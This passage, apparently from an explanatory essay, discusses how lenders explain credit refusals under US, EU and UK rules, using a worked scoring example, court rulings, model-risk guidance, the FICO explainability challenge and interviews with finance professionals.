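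Some states want lenders to do more. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Refused applicants will be able to correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. A lender's federal notice can meet the state's disclosure duty if it also contains what Colorado requires.

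### One refusal, two correct sets of reasons

Even for a model that anyone can read, the law doesn't determine a single list of reasons. Suppose a lender uses the formula

$$\text{score} = 650 - u + 0.5m - 10q$$

where *u* is utilisation (the percentage of her available credit that the applicant is using), *m* is the length of her credit history in months, and *q* is the number of inquiries, meaning recent checks of her credit record by lenders. The pass mark is 635. An applicant with 60% utilisation, 24 months of history and 4 inquiries scores 650 − 60 + 12 − 40 = 562, so the lender refuses her.

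The lender chooses its reasons by comparing her points on each factor with the average points of another group. That group could be all applicants, who average 30% utilisation, 120 months and 2 inquiries, or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark, who average 20%, 40 months and 1 inquiry.

| Factor | Her points | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed |
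|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −60 | 30 | 40 |
| Length of history | +12 | 48 | 8 |
| Inquiries | −40 | 20 | 30 |

Her short credit history is the most important reason under the first method of comparison and the least important under the second, where credit utilisation ranks first. The commentary to Regulation B names both methods and accepts either, as well as any other method that produces substantially similar results to one of them.

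With three factors, the lender could list them all, and the choice of method would change only their order. Real scorecards have more factors than fit in a letter. If this lender gave two reasons, the first method would produce "length of history" and "utilisation", and the second "utilisation" and "inquiries". The CFPB's sample letter introduces its list as the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants", without specifying which ones.

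Both lists are faithful to the formula, but the first explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, while the second explains why she scored lower than people who barely got a loan. She probably wants to know the latter if she plans to apply again. The people who barely got a loan were approved even though they also had fairly short histories.

She can't tell from either list what would have been enough. She is 73 points short, and cutting her utilisation to zero would add only 60. If she had no recent inquiries and cut her utilisation to 27%, she would score exactly 635. If she only waited, she would need another 146 months, or more than twelve years. A counterfactual explanation like this would help her more than either list, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

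Choosing between the two groups means choosing a baseline, and the choice of baseline also changed the attributions for the flagged payment. When a formula only adds separate terms, each shortfall in the table equals that factor's Shapley value, with the group's averages as the baseline.

A neural network creates a further problem because it doesn't assign separate points to each input that the lender could compare with an average. The lender has to choose an attribution method as well as a baseline, and somebody then has to decide whether the result is "substantially similar" to that of a comparison that is impossible for a neural network. An additive model without terms for pairs of inputs avoids this problem, because the lender can read the applicant's points off each curve and use either official method.

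### The European rulings on credit scores

In the European Union, a refused loan applicant's rights come mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people and entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. But banks often buy credit scores from agencies, so it was unclear whether the bank or the agency had made the decision.

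A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, supplied it with her credit score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

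Whether the ruling applies depends on how heavily the decision relies on the score, so a bank can't avoid it just by having an employee sign the refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that seriously weighs the score against other evidence may fall outside the ruling.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough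 to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment therefore gives little support to the view that companies should satisfy applicants by publishing their algorithms. It does require the explanation to be faithful to what the company actually did. The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, so a European lender could tell the applicant with 562 points about the 27% utilisation and the inquiries. The US rules would entitle her to the names of the main factors but not to the amounts by which she missed.

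#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

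Companies have good reason to keep their scoring models secret, especially simple ones, which are easier to copy. The invented lender's formula contains four numbers, the constant and three weights. Four applicants with sufficiently different records who know their exact scores could work out these numbers by solving four equations. Copying a network with a million weights takes far more effort, so a company that sells scores has a commercial reason to prefer an opaque model. Letting a judge or regulator see the formula in confidence removes some of that reason.

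#### Whether explanations help people game the score

Lenders also worry that applicants who know the reasons for a credit decision will change their behaviour just to raise their scores. Suppose an applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000. She can pay off $3,000, which halves her utilisation and adds 30 points to her score. She can also halve her utilisation by opening another card with a $10,000 limit. The extra inquiry lowers her score by 10 points, so she gains 20 points without repaying anything.

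The lender should welcome the first response. Someone who pays off half her debt to get a loan has probably become a safer borrower, so a score that encourages this does some good. The second response exploits utilisation, a badly chosen factor. The lender could replace it with debt as a share of income, which a new card doesn't change. The lender is more likely to notice the weakness if its staff can read the formula. Keeping the formula secret wouldn't remove the weakness, and people could still find it by trial and error.

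Honest applicants and careful lenders won't eliminate gaming. Models that rely on behaviour that is easy to change, such as how often someone opens the bank's app, are easy to fool once people know what they measure. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight studied this in a field experiment in Kenya, where people could earn money by changing how they used their smartphones to suit a decision rule. The researchers designed rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. These rules did better than ones from standard machine learning, even though people knew how they worked. A lender can apparently reveal its rule and keep much of its accuracy if it designs the rule with people's responses in mind.

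Fraud detection is a harder case because explaining the model can help thieves evade it. A thief who learns that payments above $900 to new payees trigger a check will send $890. A bank can reasonably explain its fraud model in detail to validators and investigators while telling the customer only that it has stopped a payment and how to get it released.

### What a bank's validators check

For fifteen years, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, issued in April 2011. Banks were expected to validate a model by examining whether its design and assumptions made sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", in which people with enough expertise, independence and influence criticise a model and can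 get it changed.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, SR 26-2, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of check but ties the amount of work more closely to how much a model matters. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unlawful or unsafe practices.

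The new guidance gives interpretability a modest role. Validators can often judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. For some models, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A validator could therefore approve a neural network based partly on SHAP values, or could compare it with a scorecard and use no interpretability method.

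Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes and measuring which inputs it relies on can reveal different faults. Suppose a network estimates a 4% chance of default for a group of borrowers, and 4% of them do default. The comparison would reveal no fault. If an interpretability measure showed that the estimates depended heavily on rising house prices, validators would know to test the model on a period when prices fell. The lender could then set aside more money for losses or limit the model's use before a downturn began.

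The guidance also applies when a bank buys a model from a vendor who won't disclose the code, data or method. It is still good practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. The guidance doesn't oblige the vendor to cooperate, so a bank, like an army or a hospital, has to secure the right to this information in its contract.

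### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the risks under their general rules. The regulators announced they would ask for public comments on how banks should manage such models. In May, the OCC listed a lack of explainability among the governance problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

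The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners that uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and it covers credit decisions. It advises examiners to consider the possible consequences of a failure rather than technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

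According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's illustrative method for rating risk includes explainability. It rates explainability by whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as notices of refusal to applicants. The OCC's example of real-time credit decisions falls in the highest of four risk tiers.

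Asking for a traceable rationale is sensible, but an examiner would also need to ask how the bank knows that the rationale is the model's actual reason for the decision. The kind of test that suits a driving model's stated reasons would work here too. If the model refuses an applicant for "high utilisation", the bank could set her utilisation to zero and see whether the model still refuses her.

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking creates no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the wording is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does recognise that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with each update or new prompt, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And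 Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

US regulators are already asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A bank could answer much of this with a good log, but, as with military agents, the log wouldn't necessarily show why an agent acted as it did.

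### Whether supervisors should accept opaque models

Few existing rules on model risk mention explainability directly, according to *Managing explanations* (2025), by Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world. Explainability is instead implicit in requirements to document a model, validate it and have independent reviewers challenge it. Banks struggle to meet these requirements with complex AI, and the usual explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable.

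They suggest that a supervisor could accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. For some uses, such as calculating how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors might restrict complex models or set stricter conditions.

This approach is reasonable for losses that fall on the bank, whose managers and supervisors can decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. It works less well for the refused applicant, who is owed a true reason however accurate the model is. A bank might therefore use an opaque network to forecast losses on its whole loan book and an additive model to decide who gets a loan.

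The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) puts somewhat more weight on interpretability. Its principles on model risk, which took effect in May 2024, apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks may consider interpretability and explainability, among other factors, when rating an AI model's complexity, and a higher rating can lead to more rigorous validation. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so the principles could cover a language model that drafts credit assessments. The US definition covers only quantitative estimates, and SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI.

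A bank with offices in London and New York could therefore have to treat the same language model as a model in one city and as ordinary software in the other. The consultancy CRA observes in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that international approaches are increasingly diverging.

### The FICO challenge

The trade-off between explainability and performance matters only if simple models predict worse. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran a competition that incidentally tested whether they do. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on homes and had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers wanted them to build a black-box model and explain it.

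A team from IBM Research won with a short set of if-then rules. A team at Duke University that included Rudin submitted a model that sorts the information into ten themes, scores the risk of each theme and then combines the ten scores. A reader can examine each step. The Duke team found that this model was about as accurate as the best black boxes it had tried, and FICO gave it a special award.

The result supports Rudin's general claim about structured data in the industry where people most often assume the opposite. However, before the competition began, FICO had already turned the raw credit reports into 23 meaningful measures, including a summary of the applicant's risk. Experts had therefore done much of the difficult work, which left fewer patterns for a complex model to find.

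Raw behavioural data may give complex models more of an advantage. Small improvements can also be worth a lot to a lender. If a lender makes 100,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses half the money in each default, a model that prevents one more default per thousand loans saves $500,000. A lender may therefore not be satisfied with an interpretable model that is "about as accurate" as a black box, though the saving doesn't justify a black box by itself.

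### What finance professionals put first

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked twenty people who had worked with AI in finance to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. The researchers found the interviewees, most of whom worked in Europe, through their own contacts and other participants. They rightly rely on the reasons people gave instead of calculating statistics from the rankings. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

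The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for any system. If a system met them, whether staff would use it depended on how easy it was to understand. Cost and speed mainly limited what was practical. One participant, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial firm would not get approval for a system without explainability.

That comment suggests that the categories in the ranking overlap. If regulators demand explanations, people who put compliance first are also prioritizing explainability, at least the kind that satisfies a regulator. "Ease of understanding" may have ranked lower partly because participants had already counted some of it under compliance. However, one interviewee in a more lightly regulated market reported that regulators didn't really ask how the models worked.

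The European Central Bank's 2025 guide to the models that banks use for capital requirements permits machine learning if the bank can explain the model adequately and the model's performance justifies its complexity. Two participants said that the central bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow black-box models in decision-making, which seems to overstate official policy. But a bank that expects a long argument with its supervisor may avoid such models even without a ban.

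Another participant had built a credit model for a bank in Asia from unusual data, such as app logins and cash machine use, and said it helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. The business staff couldn't understand the SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. The participant had to sort the factors by hand into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it and those with a more complex effect. In the United States, the lender would also have had to name "app logins" in a refusal letter if they were a principal reason for the decision, though the applicant might well not have understood why they were relevant.

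Some banks now use language models for this kind of translation. One interviewee used them to make Shapley values easier to understand, and another warned that the text might bear little relation to the input and needed constant manual checking. A bank can automate part of that checking by swapping the SHAP values of two factors, such as utilisation and inquiries, and asking for a new paragraph. If the paragraph still gives utilisation as the main reason, the language model is giving the usual explanation for a refusal rather than reporting the SHAP values.
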